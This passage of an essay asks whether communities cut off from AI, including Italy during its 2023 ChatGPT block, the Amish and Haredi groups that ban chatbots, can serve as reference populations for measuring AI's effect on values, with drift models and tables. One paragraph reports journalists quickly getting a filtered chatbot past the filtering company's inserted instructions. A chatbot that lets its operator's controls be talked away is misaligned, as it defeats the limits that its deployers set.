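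One of Bonabi and colleagues' results bears on how people treat each other. They counted how often programmers reviewed one another's code, reported problems and joined discussions. The block had no detectable effect on this activity, but after it ended, Italians did 9.6% more of these things than before the block. Bonabi and colleagues think that getting the chatbot back freed up time for helping others. But Italians had the same chatbot before the block, so its return shouldn't have raised them above their earlier level. They may have been catching up, or something else may have changed in Italy that May.

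*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared financial analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same Italian companies. The foreign analysts are a good comparison group because they were forecasting the same earnings. The Italians issued fewer forecasts during the block, and forecast accuracy fell. The gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell shares widened, a sign of a less efficient market. An earlier version, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that the gap widened more for companies that few analysts followed. The team also checked the analysts' reports with software that detects AI-written text and found less AI use during the block, which is some direct evidence that the block worked on the analysts in the study.

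Such evidence matters because the block was easy to get round. A virtual private network (VPN) makes a computer in Milan appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated how many people tried this by comparing Italy with a synthetic control, a statistical composite of unaffected EU countries. On Google's scale of relative interest, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points above the synthetic control on the first working day of the block and averaged 21 points above it over the week. Use of a hard-to-detect entrance to Tor, a network that hides where a user is, rose by about 9%.

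Nobody knows how many of the programmers in these studies got round the block. If a quarter of ChatGPT's effect persisted because of such workarounds, the measured fall of 6.4% would correspond to a true fall of about 8.5%. The teams also disagree about what else Italians could use. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that rival chatbots such as Claude and Bard were still accessible, but Bonabi and colleagues give launch dates showing that neither had reached Europe. GitHub's own coding assistant remained available throughout, though Bonabi and colleagues found no sign that programmers switched to it. Insulation was hard to establish for one product in one country over four weeks, so it will be harder to establish for AI in general.

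None of this research measured values. The outcomes were code, forecasts and share prices, and *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews* (Gu and Spann, 2025) used the block to study how many reviews consumers write. This is partly because GitHub and stock exchanges already keep daily records of everyone's activity, whereas a survey of moral attitudes has to begin before the block does, and the Italian authority gave no warning.

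A survey might have found nothing anyway, because blocking ChatGPT stops people from using it but doesn't make them forget what they picked up from it. If daily use shifts people's priorities only temporarily, as the conversations in *Deflecting the Value Compass* did, Italians should have drifted back towards their old priorities during the four-week block while the French did not. If months of use have a lasting effect, Italians would have kept their new priorities through April and the two countries would have looked alike. A block can therefore reveal only temporary influence, which is the kind that matters least in the long run.

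### The advantage of an accident

Notel's residents lacked television because of where they lived, not because they had rejected it, so they were probably much like people in Unitel in religion, temperament and openness to new things. A town that had refused television on principle would probably have been less like Unitel. Accidental non-exposure limits self-selection, which is hard to correct for statistically afterwards because researchers can adjust only for differences they have thought to measure.

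However, television came late to remote places rather than to a random sample of places. One example is the Algonkian-speaking communities of northern Manitoba, which researchers began to study in 1972 (Canada Department of Communications, 1980). Such communities may be changing for other reasons when television arrives, as Fiji was. A road, a school or a wage economy often comes at about the same time.

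How people respond when they can get a technology is a good test of whether they lacked it by accident. In Nadroga, the share of girls with a television at home rose from 41% to 71% in three years. Italians looked for ways round the ChatGPT block on its first working day. Such eagerness suggests that a group didn't choose to go without, which makes the comparison better, but it also means the comparison will soon end, because people who want a technology tend to get it.

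Exceptions occur where people have no way to get access. For more than three decades, most East Germans could watch West German television, but people in a few regions beyond the signal's reach could not, though television ownership was just as common there. The comparison lasted that long only because the border was closed.

AI has no obvious equivalent of the towns without television. Kreitmeir and Raschky list China, Eritrea, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the countries where ChatGPT wasn't accessible. Their residents mostly didn't choose this, but the countries differ from France or Canada in so many other ways that a gap in values would be almost impossible to interpret. Some also have their own chatbots. People without internet access also go without AI by accident, but they tend to be poorer and more remote than the people they would have to stand in for.

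A company could instead create these conditions deliberately by choosing at random which towns receive a new assistant first and paying for surveys of values in all of them beforehand. Companies already launch products in some countries months after others, as the dates that Bonabi and colleagues give for Bard and Claude show. Researchers would then have many towns like Notel to study, so local circumstances such as one sawmill would no longer be a concern. The comparison would work only if the product were unlike those people already had, and only until the last town received it. Studying effects on values that take twenty years to appear would require communities that go without AI for twenty years while it is available around them, and such communities have usually chosen to do so rather than being assigned at random.

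## The Amish: restricting technology, dividing over it, and using ChatGPT

The Amish are the most obvious candidates for a reference population. For generations they have refused to own cars or televisions or to connect their homes to the electricity grid, while living among people who do all three. They are Christians whose churches trace their roots to the Anabaptist movement in sixteenth-century Europe, and more than 300,000 of them lived in the United States and Canada in 2015. Unlike the lack of television in Notel, their restrictions are deliberate. They also keep revising them, and by 2026 some Amish business owners were using ChatGPT.

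### How a church decides

Each Amish congregation, or church district, has its own Ordnung (German for "order"), a set of rules on dress, conduct and technology. The historian Steven Nolt, in *You hold the whole world in your hand*, explains that members review the Ordnung twice a year, before communion, and that every baptised man and woman has an equal vote. A bishop can't decide for the church, but he manages the agenda, so he can delay a decision or overlook a device that members are gradually adopting. By some accounts, two objectors are enough to block a change. The Amish have no headquarters or national conference. Pressure on a district comes mostly from neighbouring districts, which may refuse to share communion with a church they think has gone too far.

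Amish districts rarely write down their Ordnung, so anyone who wants to use a district as a reference population will usually have no document showing what the Ordnung required before chatbots arrived. They would have to rely on members' memories, which may have shifted along with their views.

Amish churches rule out few technologies altogether. According to Nolt, their main worry is that a device will make people independent of each other, so they often distinguish between using a thing and owning it. A man who isn't allowed to own a car can hire a driver, so he still relies on someone else.

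The history of the telephone shows how these judgments change. Amish households in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, installed telephones in the early 1900s and gave them up in 1910, after gossip on the lines caused quarrels. Families then put up shared booths at the ends of farm lanes, and in time business owners moved their phones closer to their shops. In the early 1990s Amish builders started carrying cell phones because new housing developments had no landlines yet. Nolt thinks many churches would have come to accept cell phones if the phones had not then gained cameras and internet access. Some districts have since replaced members' cell phones with a box that carries ordinary calls over the cellular network but can't send texts or open web pages.

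Twice in this history, Amish churches made members give up a technology they were already using, which few other communities manage to do. A district may therefore adopt AI in the next five years, or give it up if members already use it.

### Farmland, business and the home

Amish rules on technology are looser in places further from children. Most Amish schools have a clock, a stove, a hand pump and no other technology. Homes have a little more, and workshops have more than homes. A builder working for outsiders on a distant site may use tools that his church would forbid in a shop beside his house. New technology therefore tends to enter Amish life through business.

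More Amish people are in business than before, partly because farmland is scarce. Peaceful Societies' *Amish Adopt, but Question, Modern Technology* (2017) summarises a New York Times report from Lancaster County, where large families don't have enough farmland for all their children. Some Amish people move to less populated regions, while others take jobs or open businesses in town and find they need the internet. Michigan Public (2013) also reported that the Amish were adopting technology faster, partly because more of them were entrepreneurs.

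For *Amish Workarounds*, Ems (2014) interviewed five church leaders in northern Indiana, all of whom owned businesses. One, whom she calls Amos, discovered with his partners that they had lost $200,000 by underpricing their goods. They installed a computerised stock system on a machine with the internet disabled, although they weren't sure this was right. They were also considering taking on a non-Amish majority owner, who could run a more high-tech business. Several of the men paid outsiders to build websites, file taxes or bank online for them. Amos saw a benefit in this, because it made it harder for him to use the technology in ways he thought he shouldn't.

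Business pressure doesn't always loosen the rules. The Andy Weaver churches, a group centred on Holmes County, Ohio, have moved out of farming more than other Amish, and only about 6% still farm. Their rules remain stricter than those of the larger body of Amish around them, and they keep an estimated 97% of their children in the church.

Ems later spent a total of three years in Amish communities, and in *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over* she describes devices designed to fit Amish values. One is the "black-box phone", a landline telephone that connects to the cellular network and runs off a vehicle's cigarette lighter. Building crews share the phone, which is awkward to carry, and everyone nearby can hear the conversation. Another is a computer without internet, sound, photographs or games, which Allen Hoover, a Mennonite, introduced in 2005. Hoover told The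 Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he sells roughly 400 a year and that some communities banned even these computers.

In *Virtually Amish* (2021), which shares its title with her book, Ems concludes that the Amish take part in the global economy while keeping their cultural and spiritual autonomy. But according to Anabaptist World's *Tech-savvy Amish*, the psychologist Charles Jantzi suggested in 2017 that social media would eventually undermine values central to Amish culture.

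Ems relied mainly on interviews with leaders, who have some reason to believe that their rules work. Her own observations are more mixed. She repeatedly met people who owned cell phones despite a church rule against it, and in one couple's bedroom she saw a phone charger about five feet from the baby's crib. She takes the broken rules as a sign that members are free to adapt, not as hypocrisy. She may be right about their motives, but a district's Ordnung is still poor evidence of how insulated its members are.

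### ChatGPT in Holmes County

In May 2026 New York Magazine published Erik German's account of Amish people using AI in Holmes County. The United States has about 2,600 Amish churches, and each decides about technology for itself, according to *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026), QOSHE's repost of the opening. The early adopters German describes belong to one extended family, the Wengerds. Daniel Wengerd is a minister in a church of the Old Order, the main body of horse-and-buggy Amish. His church forbids smartphones and social media but allows flip phones, e-bikes, solar power and religiously filtered internet access.

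Members of the family use chatbots to write emails, draft contracts and make spreadsheets. Ian Wengerd, whose metal-fabrication company employs about 30 people, began testing ChatGPT soon after it came out. Futurism quotes him as saying that if he tried to do business with only a fax machine and voicemail, "I'd have to shut my doors." He was describing modern office technology in general, so the remark doesn't show that he would have to close without ChatGPT.

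Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* retells the story of Lewis Wengerd, a 21-year-old who works for a concrete contractor and whose church bans smartphones. He had to research an excavating machine and had no computer to hand, so he used his flip phone to call 1-800-CHATGPT, where an AI-generated voice answers questions. The number should also work from a black-box phone, a shared booth at the end of a farm lane, and almost any other telephone that an Amish church has approved. Churches have spent decades judging telephones by features such as cameras and web access, but this service works over an ordinary voice call.

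In 2014 Ems suggested that rules of this kind suit devices with limited functions and might need revising as technologies became more versatile. One of the leaders she interviewed would accept a cell phone as a tool for work but considered a smartphone "more of a toy". That distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot, because a program that can draft a contract can also draft other kinds of text. Daniel Wengerd, who had taken part in his church's decisions about smartphones and the internet, used a chatbot to write his wife a Valentine's note. She was touched, but the note was so eloquent that she asked him whether ChatGPT had written it.

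The note is a small example of leakage. Wengerd's wife noticed because she knew how her husband writes, and she would have been less likely to notice in a letter from a supplier.

Using AI only at work may still limit its influence. John Wengerd, a 19-year-old cousin of Ian's, told German that he can't lie in bed asking a chatbot questions, because at home he is riding a horse or feeding chickens. Discussing invoices with a chatbot for an hour may be less likely to change someone's values than discussing his marriage with it. Nobody appears to have tested this among the Amish.

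### How much AI use a reference population can tolerate

Marcus Yoder, a historian at the Amish and Mennonite Heritage Center, estimates that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County have internet access and that fewer than 10% of those have tried generative AI. Amish America applies these estimates to a settlement of about 40,000 people, so at most about 2,000 of them, or 5%, have tried it.

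This is one expert's estimate, and no survey supports it. The base population is also uncertain, because the figure of nearly 40,000 in WPXI's *As multiple sex abuse cases hit Amish country, women urge leaders to protect victims* includes neighbouring Wayne County. Amish America doubts whether the estimate allows for young people, who often have easier access to smartphones. The Amish don't hold children to the church's rules until they ask for baptism, usually between 17 and 21, and in some communities teenagers own things their parents aren't allowed to own. Many teenagers therefore have the least protection from AI while their values are still forming.

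If the estimate is roughly right, direct use would hardly affect a comparison. Suppose 5% of the Amish used AI just as outsiders do, and it had no effect on the other 95%. The leakage term L would be 0.05, and a 12-point effect on users would appear as 11.4 points.

Indirect influence could be much larger, and counting Amish users would miss it. An average district had about 136 people in 2015, so 5% is about seven, but users are probably concentrated in the more progressive and business-minded churches. Some users are also unusually influential. A minister who gets an idea from a chatbot can pass it on to a whole congregation without anyone, perhaps including him, knowing where it came from. The outsiders who handle an Amish firm's website or correspondence may also use AI.

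### A century of divisions

Amish churches were changing and dividing long before AI. The Swartzentruber Amish broke away from the main body in Holmes County in 1913 (some accounts say 1917). The Andy Weaver Amish followed in 1952, over how strictly to shun people who had left the church. Weaver, a conservative minister, opposed "drift", by which he meant movement towards mainstream society. New Order churches emerged in the 1960s, and the New Order Fellowship in the 1980s.

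These groups have a common origin, and many of their members still live in the same county, but their rules now differ a great deal. Published comparisons disagree on some details, such as whether Andy Weaver churches allow chain saws. The following table includes only technologies on which they agree:

| Technology | Swartzentruber | Andy Weaver | Holmes Old Order | New Order (non-electric) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
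| Indoor flush toilet | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pickup baler | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Power lawn mower | No | No | Some | Yes |
| Mechanical milker | No | No | No | Yes |
| Tractor for fieldwork | No | No | No | No |

Of the fifteen technologies in the full comparison, the non-electric New Order churches allow fourteen. The Swartzentruber churches always allow motorised washing machines, sometimes allow pneumatic tools, and allow none of the others. AI did not cause these differences. A researcher who treated the Swartzentrubers as holdouts and the New Order as users of some new technology, and who had no records from before the divisions, could easily mistake differences that are decades older for effects of that technology.

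A church's rules about machines are only a rough guide to its values. Two churches may ban the same milking machine for different reasons, or disagree about it but share a view of what people owe their parents. But Amish churches have also divided over shunning, which concerns how to treat a former member, who may be a brother or a daughter.

A division also changes a group's average view even if nobody changes their mind. Ems summarises research by Dachang Cong on a settlement in northern Indiana that argued over kerosene refrigerators in the 1980s. Most members favoured them, one conservative bishop lost his position, and a small faction moved to southern Michigan. Suppose that 300 members of a hypothetical church of 500 approve of refrigerators, and half of the 200 opponents leave to form a new church. Approval rises from 60% to 75% in the original church and is zero in the new one, although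 no individual's view has changed. Researchers can avoid mistaking this for a change in people's views by following individuals, including those who leave.

It isn't clear how many Amish affiliations there are. An affiliation is roughly a family of churches with similar rules. Amish America's *What are Amish “Affiliations”?* cites Donald Kraybill, Karen Johnson-Weiner and Steven Nolt's book *The Amish*, which counts three or four at the start of the twentieth century and more than 40 today. Petrovich (2017), in *More Than Forty Amish Affiliations?*, objects that their own table lists at least fifteen founded before 1900, and that they often count a place as an affiliation. He prefers to count six major affiliations and a few outliers, and notes that four affiliations account for roughly 97% of districts in Holmes County.

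The Amish would be too varied to serve as a single reference population. A Swartzentruber bishop quoted in *The Amish* calls the Lancaster Amish "as different from us as you [English] are". The Amish would also poorly represent the general public, since they are rural and devout, belong to churches that adults choose to join, and mostly leave school after eighth grade, which the Supreme Court has allowed.

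### Drift by random copying

The Amish divided for reasons they could state, but groups can also move apart by chance, as a simple model shows. In a group of N people, a share p hold some view. In each round, everyone adopts the view that a randomly chosen member held in the round before. The expected share stays at p because nobody favours either view. But some people happen to be copied more than others, so the actual share moves up or down, and the next round starts from the new share. Geneticists use the same model for gene variants that bring no advantage.

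To find the size of the movement, call the current share x and consider x(1 − x), which measures disagreement within the group. It is highest when the group is evenly split and zero when everyone agrees. On average, each round of copying multiplies it by (1 − 1/N), so after t rounds its expected value is p(1 − p)(1 − 1/N)^t. The disagreement that a group loses internally reappears as uncertainty about where the group will end up:

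Variance after t rounds = p(1 − p)[1 − (1 − 1/N)^t]

The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the share typically strays from where it began. Starting from an even split, it is as follows, in percentage points:

| People in the group (N) | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 | 21 | 40 |
| 136 (an average Amish district) | 4 | 13 | 28 |
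| 500 | 2 | 7 | 15 |

In the invented survey on family duty, support fell 9 points more among AI users than in the reference group. AI users number in the millions, so random copying would barely move their average. But in a reference group of 500 people, ten rounds of random copying alone would produce a difference of 9 points or more about one time in five. In a group of 50, this would happen well over half the time. Interviewing every member would remove sampling error but not this difference, because the group's views really would have changed, though not because of AI.

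These figures depend on how long a round lasts, which nobody has measured for the Amish or any other group. If people reconsider a moral view once every ten years, less than half a round has passed since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Random drift in a group of 500 would then be only a point or two, and a gap of 9 points would be hard to explain by chance. If a round lasts a year, chance could more easily produce a gap that large.

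People also copy some members more than others. If everyone in a district of 500 takes their views from the same 50 respected elders, the district drifts about as much as a group of 50. On the other hand, Amish churches expect anyone who wants a change to justify it, and their twice-yearly review mostly reaffirms existing custom, which should slow drift. Nolt observes that churches have much more room to experiment where no tradition exists. They have no tradition about chatbots, so their rules on AI may diverge more quickly than their rules on dress.

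Other changes move steadily in one direction. News 5 Cleveland's *Holmes County creates road safety guide for e-bike riders and Amish community members* reports that Holmes County residents have been switching from buggies to e-bikes. WPXI describes a change closer to values. Amish women around Holmes County have begun to speak publicly against church leaders who, they say, covered up sexual abuse and domestic violence, and one told a meeting of more than 100 Amish people that leaders should protect victims. A survey might well find that deference to ministers declined in the same settlement and the same years that the Wengerds took up ChatGPT. But the women give their own reasons, and nothing in the report connects their campaign with AI.

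### Many small groups instead of one

Random drift partly cancels out when separate groups are averaged, because they drift in different directions. Averaging six equally large groups cuts the standard deviation by a factor of about 2.4, and averaging forty cuts it by about 6.3. Petrovich's dispute with Kraybill and colleagues therefore matters in practice, because a researcher who counted forty independent groups when there were only six would be far too confident. Amish districts watch their neighbours closely, so their drift probably isn't independent even across affiliations.

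Separation itself has some benefit, which strengthens the case for preserving values in many small communities rather than one large one. Over ten rounds, the average of ten isolated groups of 50 drifts about as much as a single group of 500. After 500 rounds, the standard deviation is 40 points for the single group but only 16 for the average of the ten. By then each small group has almost certainly become unanimous, but they haven't all settled on the same view.

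The 2,600 Amish churches might be more useful to compare with each other than with everyone else. A researcher could survey 100 districts that allow filtered internet access and 100 similar districts that don't, then repeat the survey some years later. Both groups would share a faith, a language and a way of life, so the comparison would avoid many of the differences that complicate comparing an Amish farmer with an office worker in Cleveland.

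So few Amish people use AI that its effect would be hard to detect. With 136 people in each district and one round of copying, random drift alone would give the difference between the two sets of districts a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. If 10% of people in the internet-using districts had tried AI, and it had changed their support for some value by 12 points, their districts' averages would move by 1.2 points. That shift would be barely detectable even with perfect surveys, and it would be mixed with the effect of the rest of the internet. Surveying the AI users individually would give a clearer signal, but they chose to use AI, so self-selection would again be a problem.

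### Tasmania and cultural drift

Small groups may lose skills as well as change their opinions. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued this in 2004 about Tasmania, which rising seas separated from mainland Australia roughly ten thousand years ago. When Europeans arrived, its few thousand people had a much simpler set of tools than people on the mainland. The archaeological record suggests that their ancestors once made bone tools and ate fish, but later stopped doing both.

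In Henrich's model, each generation tries to copy its most skilled member. Most learners fall short, but a few do better than their teacher by luck or talent, and a larger population is likelier to produce such a person. The average change in skill per generation is

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where α is how far a typical learner falls short, β is how much learners' results vary, and ln N is the natural logarithm of the population. Skill declines when N is below e^(α/β − 0.577). If α is seven times β, that threshold is about 620 people. For a harder skill, with α eight times β, it is about 1,670. A shrinking or newly isolated group would therefore lose its most difficult skills first.

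Dwight Read replied in 2006 that Tasmanian tools were adequate for the way people lived there, so their simplicity needn't be a sign of loss. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that the evidence linking population size to cultural complexity is weak, and that people in small societies learn mostly from parents and other relatives, not from the best practitioner. Henrich and others defended the theory. Tasmania can't settle the matter because it is a single case with several possible explanations. Losing skills this way is still a reasonable worry for a village of 200 people who are supposed to preserve something difficult, such as a way of settling disputes by unanimous consent. It is less of a worry for the Amish, who are numerous and exchange visitors and ministers between settlements. A belief that takes no skill to hold, such as that Sunday is for rest, wouldn't be lost this way,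 though random copying could still eliminate it.

The economist Robin Hanson has the opposite concern, that very large cultures drift. He argues that a society's deepest norms used to stay roughly adaptive because there were many separate cultures, and those with harmful norms tended to shrink or disappear. He thinks this process has weakened because there are fewer distinct cultures, peace and wealth let most of them survive whatever they believe, and both norms and living conditions now change faster. The main symptom he cites is falling birth rates, and he expects insular groups with large families, such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews), to make up a much larger share of the future population.

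Random copying among everyone can't cause the drift that Hanson describes. In a population of a million, ten rounds of copying change the share of people who hold a norm by less than a fifth of a percentage point. His argument works only if people take their norms from a few prestigious sources or activists push norms in a particular direction, and both are plausible. If he is right, AI users' values would have changed quickly even without AI, and comparing them with a stable reference population would make AI's influence look larger than it is.

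Hanson's argument also gives a reason besides measurement to value separate communities, because they restore some of the variety on which selection works. But selection favours whatever helps a culture last and grow, which can include strict control over women or the shunning of people who leave. The number of Amish districts rose from nearly 2,200 in 2015 to about 2,600 in 2026. This growth is good evidence that the Amish way of life can sustain itself, but it doesn't show that Amish values are better than their neighbours'.

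## Haredi rabbis' bans on AI

Several groups of Haredim, or strictly Orthodox Jews, banned AI within months of ChatGPT's release. Some Haredim are Hasidim, who follow a hereditary leader called a rebbe. Others look mainly to the heads of yeshivas, schools where men study religious texts well into adulthood. No central body governs all Haredim, according to The Nation's *The Jewish Case Against AI*, so a ban binds only those who accept the authority of the rabbis behind it. The early bans therefore don't necessarily make Haredim better insulated from AI than the Amish.

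Haredi communities were already restricting technology when chatbots arrived. Many members carry "kosher" phones, which, according to Firstpost's *Explained*, have no messaging, video, radio or internet. Keene, in *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?*, links the American market in such devices to a night in 2012 when about 40,000 Haredi men filled a New York baseball stadium to hear rabbis condemn the internet. Ayala Fader, who wrote a book on Haredim and technology, told Keene that the rabbis originally wanted a total ban. They settled for filters once they saw that this was impossible, and online trade now supports many Haredi families.

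### The bans, 2023 to 2026

The Skver Hasidim live mostly in New Square, a village of about 10,000 people in New York State. On 27 April 2023 their religious court forbade all use of AI, "even via a telephone". In *Hasidic approaches to AI*, Cooper (2025) thinks the court took AI for a kind of internet, because its notice called the service "an open internet without any filter". Within days a member of Chabad, another Hasidic movement, released Kosher.Chat, a filtered chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Officially the chatbot gave no authoritative answers on Jewish law, but it still answered questions about it.

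That spring, leaders of the Bobov Hasidim and of both branches of Satmar also issued warnings, Gold reports in *Prominent Admorim and Rabbonim Join Call to Ban AI Technology*. Two companies that filter the internet for Haredim blocked AI websites until they could find a way to filter them. In June 2023, Sapir reports, 25 prominent rabbis signed a proclamation against chatbots.

On 4 January 2026, elders of four Hasidic dynasties and more than a dozen yeshivas met in Lakewood, New Jersey, to discuss AI. They called for a day of prayer and fasting, on which schools would warn against AI and promote phones that block it. Anyone whose responsibilities prevented a full-day fast was to fast for half the day, according to Lakewood Alerts' *Gedolei Yisroel Convene in Lakewood for Emergency Gathering to Address AI Dangers*. Rabbis held a second gathering that Thursday, but The Yeshiva World's *Second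 Lakewood Asifa Addresses Growing Concerns Over AI With Local Roshei Yeshiva* says they had not yet set a date for the fast.

In early 2026, the rabbis of Gur, a Hasidic group with followers in Israel, London and the United States, banned every form of "dialogue" with AI, even for work. According to Israel National News' *Gur Hasidim prohibit use of artificial intelligence*, the ban extends to automated customer service, but members may use supervised tools that only produce an output, such as an image.

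Aaron Teitelbaum leads one of the two branches of Satmar, which Tikvah (2026) calls the largest Hasidic group. On 28 May, in an emergency address that Satmar broadcast to its institutions around the world, he told followers to keep away from any device that gives access to AI, including kosher phones. He said families had been able to keep computers and smartphones out of the house, but "this time there is no such solution" (translated by Israel National News). On 4 August, hundreds of people attended a gathering against technology in the Israeli city of Tiberias. One speaker said that even people with permission to use filtered internet for work must not read news or shop on it, according to ערוץ 7's *רב ליטאי* (2026).

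### An ordinary phone call

The Skver court had mentioned simple telephones in 2023, but the Lakewood rabbis seem to have noticed the problem much later. Israel National News reports that they were alarmed to learn that people could reach AI by dialling a number from a phone with no internet connection, as an Amish builder did from his flip phone. In Israel a rabbinical committee decides which numbers kosher lines block, and the United States has no equivalent. The Israeli system has its own problems. The Jerusalem Post describes a dispute over blocking that reportedly affected about half a million Haredim and many hotlines, including one for suicide prevention.

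American suppliers began adding blocks to individual phone models. A newsletter for Orthodox educators, Let's Talk Tech's *AI Chatbots* (February 2026), listed several of these models and advised yeshivas to block a few core numbers on their own lines. It acknowledged that nobody can keep a complete list because anyone can create a forwarding number.

Computer filters have done no better. For *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend* (Spiriton, 2026), journalists from the Israeli investigative outlet Shomrim tested a chatbot at a public computer centre in Bnei Brak, a largely Haredi city. The centre's filter once allowed only email and government websites. It now allows chatbots too, and the filtering company tries to control them by inserting instructions. Within minutes the journalists got the chatbot to discuss theologies without a supreme being. When they posed as a student unsure about military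 service, it encouraged him to enlist, against his rabbis' ruling. A Haredi man told Spiriton that several friends had removed stricter filters because the filters made AI useless for their jobs.

AI is also built into apps that people already have. NEWSru.co.il's *В хасидских общинах США ведется дискуссия о допустимости использования ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary of a Times of Israel report, describes a customer in Brooklyn who asked a technician to remove the AI assistant from WhatsApp. The technician had been making devices kosher for ten years and had never received such a request. The founder of his organisation admitted that the organisation can't yet control these tools effectively.

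The only figures on use, from the same summary, come from an informal 2025 survey by Ruth Tsuria of Seton Hall University. In it, 94% of ultra-Orthodox respondents in the United States used AI at least weekly, and two thirds asked it about Jewish law. An informal survey may easily miss the people who obey a ban most strictly, so the true share could be far lower. But even a much lower share would distort a comparison. If 30% of a community used AI, a 12-point effect on outsiders would look like 8.4 points, by the same arithmetic as for the Amish.

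It could look smaller still if AI affects each Haredi user more than it affects other users. Let's Talk Tech argues that an office worker with internet access treats AI as one tool among many, whereas for someone without internet access a phone chatbot becomes "their window to the world". If this doubled AI's effect on each Haredi user, the same 12 points would appear as 4.8. Nobody has measured whether it does, but the argument is plausible, so a partly insulated community may be more exposed than its number of AI users suggests.

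### What the rabbis object to

Forbidden content was the main objection in 2023. It remains a concern, but by 2026 the rabbis were at least as worried about people talking with chatbots. Participants in the Lakewood meeting feared that people would come to depend on chatbots and form "emotionally deceptive" relationships with them. One participant told Keene that a person used to hearing what he wants to hear won't cope with friction in real life, including at home. The Gur rabbis wrote of people who had found "a new, available and convenient friend" and become addicted.

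The objection most particular to Haredi life concerns *ameilut*, or toil. Rashi, the eleventh-century commentator, taught that toiling in study is the essence of a life based on the Torah, the central Jewish scripture and its teaching. A man who gets a short talk for the Sabbath table from a chatbot may get a good one, but he hasn't opened the book, found a question and worked out an answer. A Haredi leader who explained this to Keene said that the process is part of what makes the learning holy, and that two people studying together connect through the divine spark in each of them, which a machine lacks.

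Rabbi Binyamin Chuta, who decides questions of Jewish law and whose daughters use AI at work, raised a different worry with Spiriton. He said that a chatbot lists every opinion on a question and the person who asked will pick the easiest, whereas a rabbi gives one ruling and expects obedience.

### Orthodox Jews who disagree

The Nation reports that other Haredi groups mocked the Lakewood ban and argued that AI has kosher uses, but it doesn't name the groups. Keene describes only online ridicule from inside and outside the Haredi world, such as an Instagram joke about the first "AI-generated fast". These accounts are evidence of dissent, but not of organised opposition.

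Organised support for AI comes mostly from elsewhere in Orthodoxy. The Orthodox Union, a large American organisation, is developing Torah-study apps. In 2025, members of Chabad asked the computer scientist Moshe Koppel for a chatbot that draws on Jewish religious sources. The result was Rav Dicta, which Koppel says should not replace a living rabbi. Similarly, according to *ChatGPT and the Shulchan Aruch* (Amar, 2026), Rabbi Aharon Harel uses AI almost every day but won't treat it as an authority on Jewish law. Cooper makes a theological case for tolerance. Hasidic writings describe some things as neutral husks that people can use for holy or unholy ends, and he suggests that chatbots belong in that category with eating, work and speech.

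The most telling disagreement comes from people with no official position. The Nation describes a mix of shame and excitement in discussions of AI on imamother.com, a forum for Orthodox women, where some users say AI motivates them to go to the doctor or dentist. One asked whether she was a horrible person for ignoring a rabbinic pronouncement, but said she couldn't believe God would rather she be "completely dysfunctional". She uses AI while still accepting that the rabbis have some authority over her. A researcher who treated the bans as a record of Haredi values would miss views like hers.

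### Insulation at the price of likeness

Because technical barriers don't block all access, the bans depend on members obeying the rules and watching each other. Teitelbaum told his followers to report anyone they knew to have a connection with AI. Earlier rules on phones show the kinds of penalties that can back such an instruction. Israel National News describes a Satmar order that said staff who kept a forbidden phone would lose their jobs and denied women smartphones under any circumstances. A rabbi in Monsey, New York, ruled that people with smartphones or unfiltered internet could not serve as witnesses under Jewish law. Shtetl's *Skver bans followers from using artificial intelligence* (2023) cites a 2015 newspaper report that Skver yeshivas could expel the children of parents who broke rules, including a requirement to have filters on cell phones.

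Rabbis' bans on AI work only among people who think a rabbi may decide which phone they own. Those people differ from the majority on authority, privacy and the roles of men and women, some of the values a researcher would most want to compare. The norms that enable a community to keep AI out therefore also seem to make it a poor stand-in for everyone else.

The argument applies only where AI is available, since the residents of Notel needed no norms to do without television. A group with one strict rule about AI could also, in principle, be ordinary in other respects. But it would need some way to enforce the rule, and Haredi rabbis rely on schools, employers and religious courts that they influenced long before AI. A more serious problem is that strong norms evidently don't guarantee insulation from AI. If Tsuria's and Spiriton's evidence is even roughly right, many Haredi communities are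 both unlike the majority and exposed to AI.

A yeshiva where pairs of men argue over a text without AI could preserve that practice for other people, even if few of them would want the rest of Haredi life.

### Comparing changes instead of levels

One answer to the trade-off is that a difference-in-differences estimate requires only that the two groups would have changed alike without AI, not that they hold the same values. But when the groups start very far apart, the result can depend on the scale used to measure change. Suppose a cultural trend unrelated to AI halves the odds (the number who agree divided by the number who don't) that a person in either group agrees with a traditional view of family duty. The percentage who agree could still fall by different amounts in the two groups.

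| Group | Agreement before | Agreement after | Change in points | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 60% | 43% | −17 | Halved |
| Haredi community | 98% | 96% | −2 | Halved |

In this invented example, the public's support fell 15 percentage points more than the other group's, and a researcher might blame AI even though AI had no effect. Support changed equally in both groups when measured in odds. Neither scale is always right, but surveys from many years before ChatGPT could show on which scale, if either, support used to change equally in both groups.

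They may not have moved together on any scale, because Haredi life is changing for its own reasons. Religion Watch's *Haredi Jews warm to Zionism, with a little help from Trump* describes young men who support Israel partly as a rebellion against the old orthodoxy and have taken up weight training and gun ownership. It also reports greater awareness of antisemitism since the Hamas attack of October 2023. ChatGPT appeared less than a year before that attack, so a shift in attitudes to authority over those years could have several causes.

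People also leave, and AI may help them do it. Malki, a 21-year-old who left an insular Hasidic community in Israel, told Spiriton that a chatbot gave her somewhere to think when her parents were trying to marry her off quickly, and she clearly believes it did her good. As with the Amish divisions, a survey of those who remain would be misleading. If the people AI influences most are the most likely to leave, the survey could even show a rise in traditional belief.

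Comparing Haredim with other Haredim might work better. Gur's followers in Israel and the United States are under the same ban on dialogue, but only the Israelis have a committee that blocks numbers. Because blocks are introduced gradually in America, people whose phone models blocked chatbots early could also be compared with people whose models did so later. Most of them presumably didn't choose their phones for that reason, so this resembles the accident of geography that made Notel useful. However, this difference in timing may last only a few months, and both comparisons would be imperfect because members can still reach AI through a computer at work.

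### Shaped by refusing

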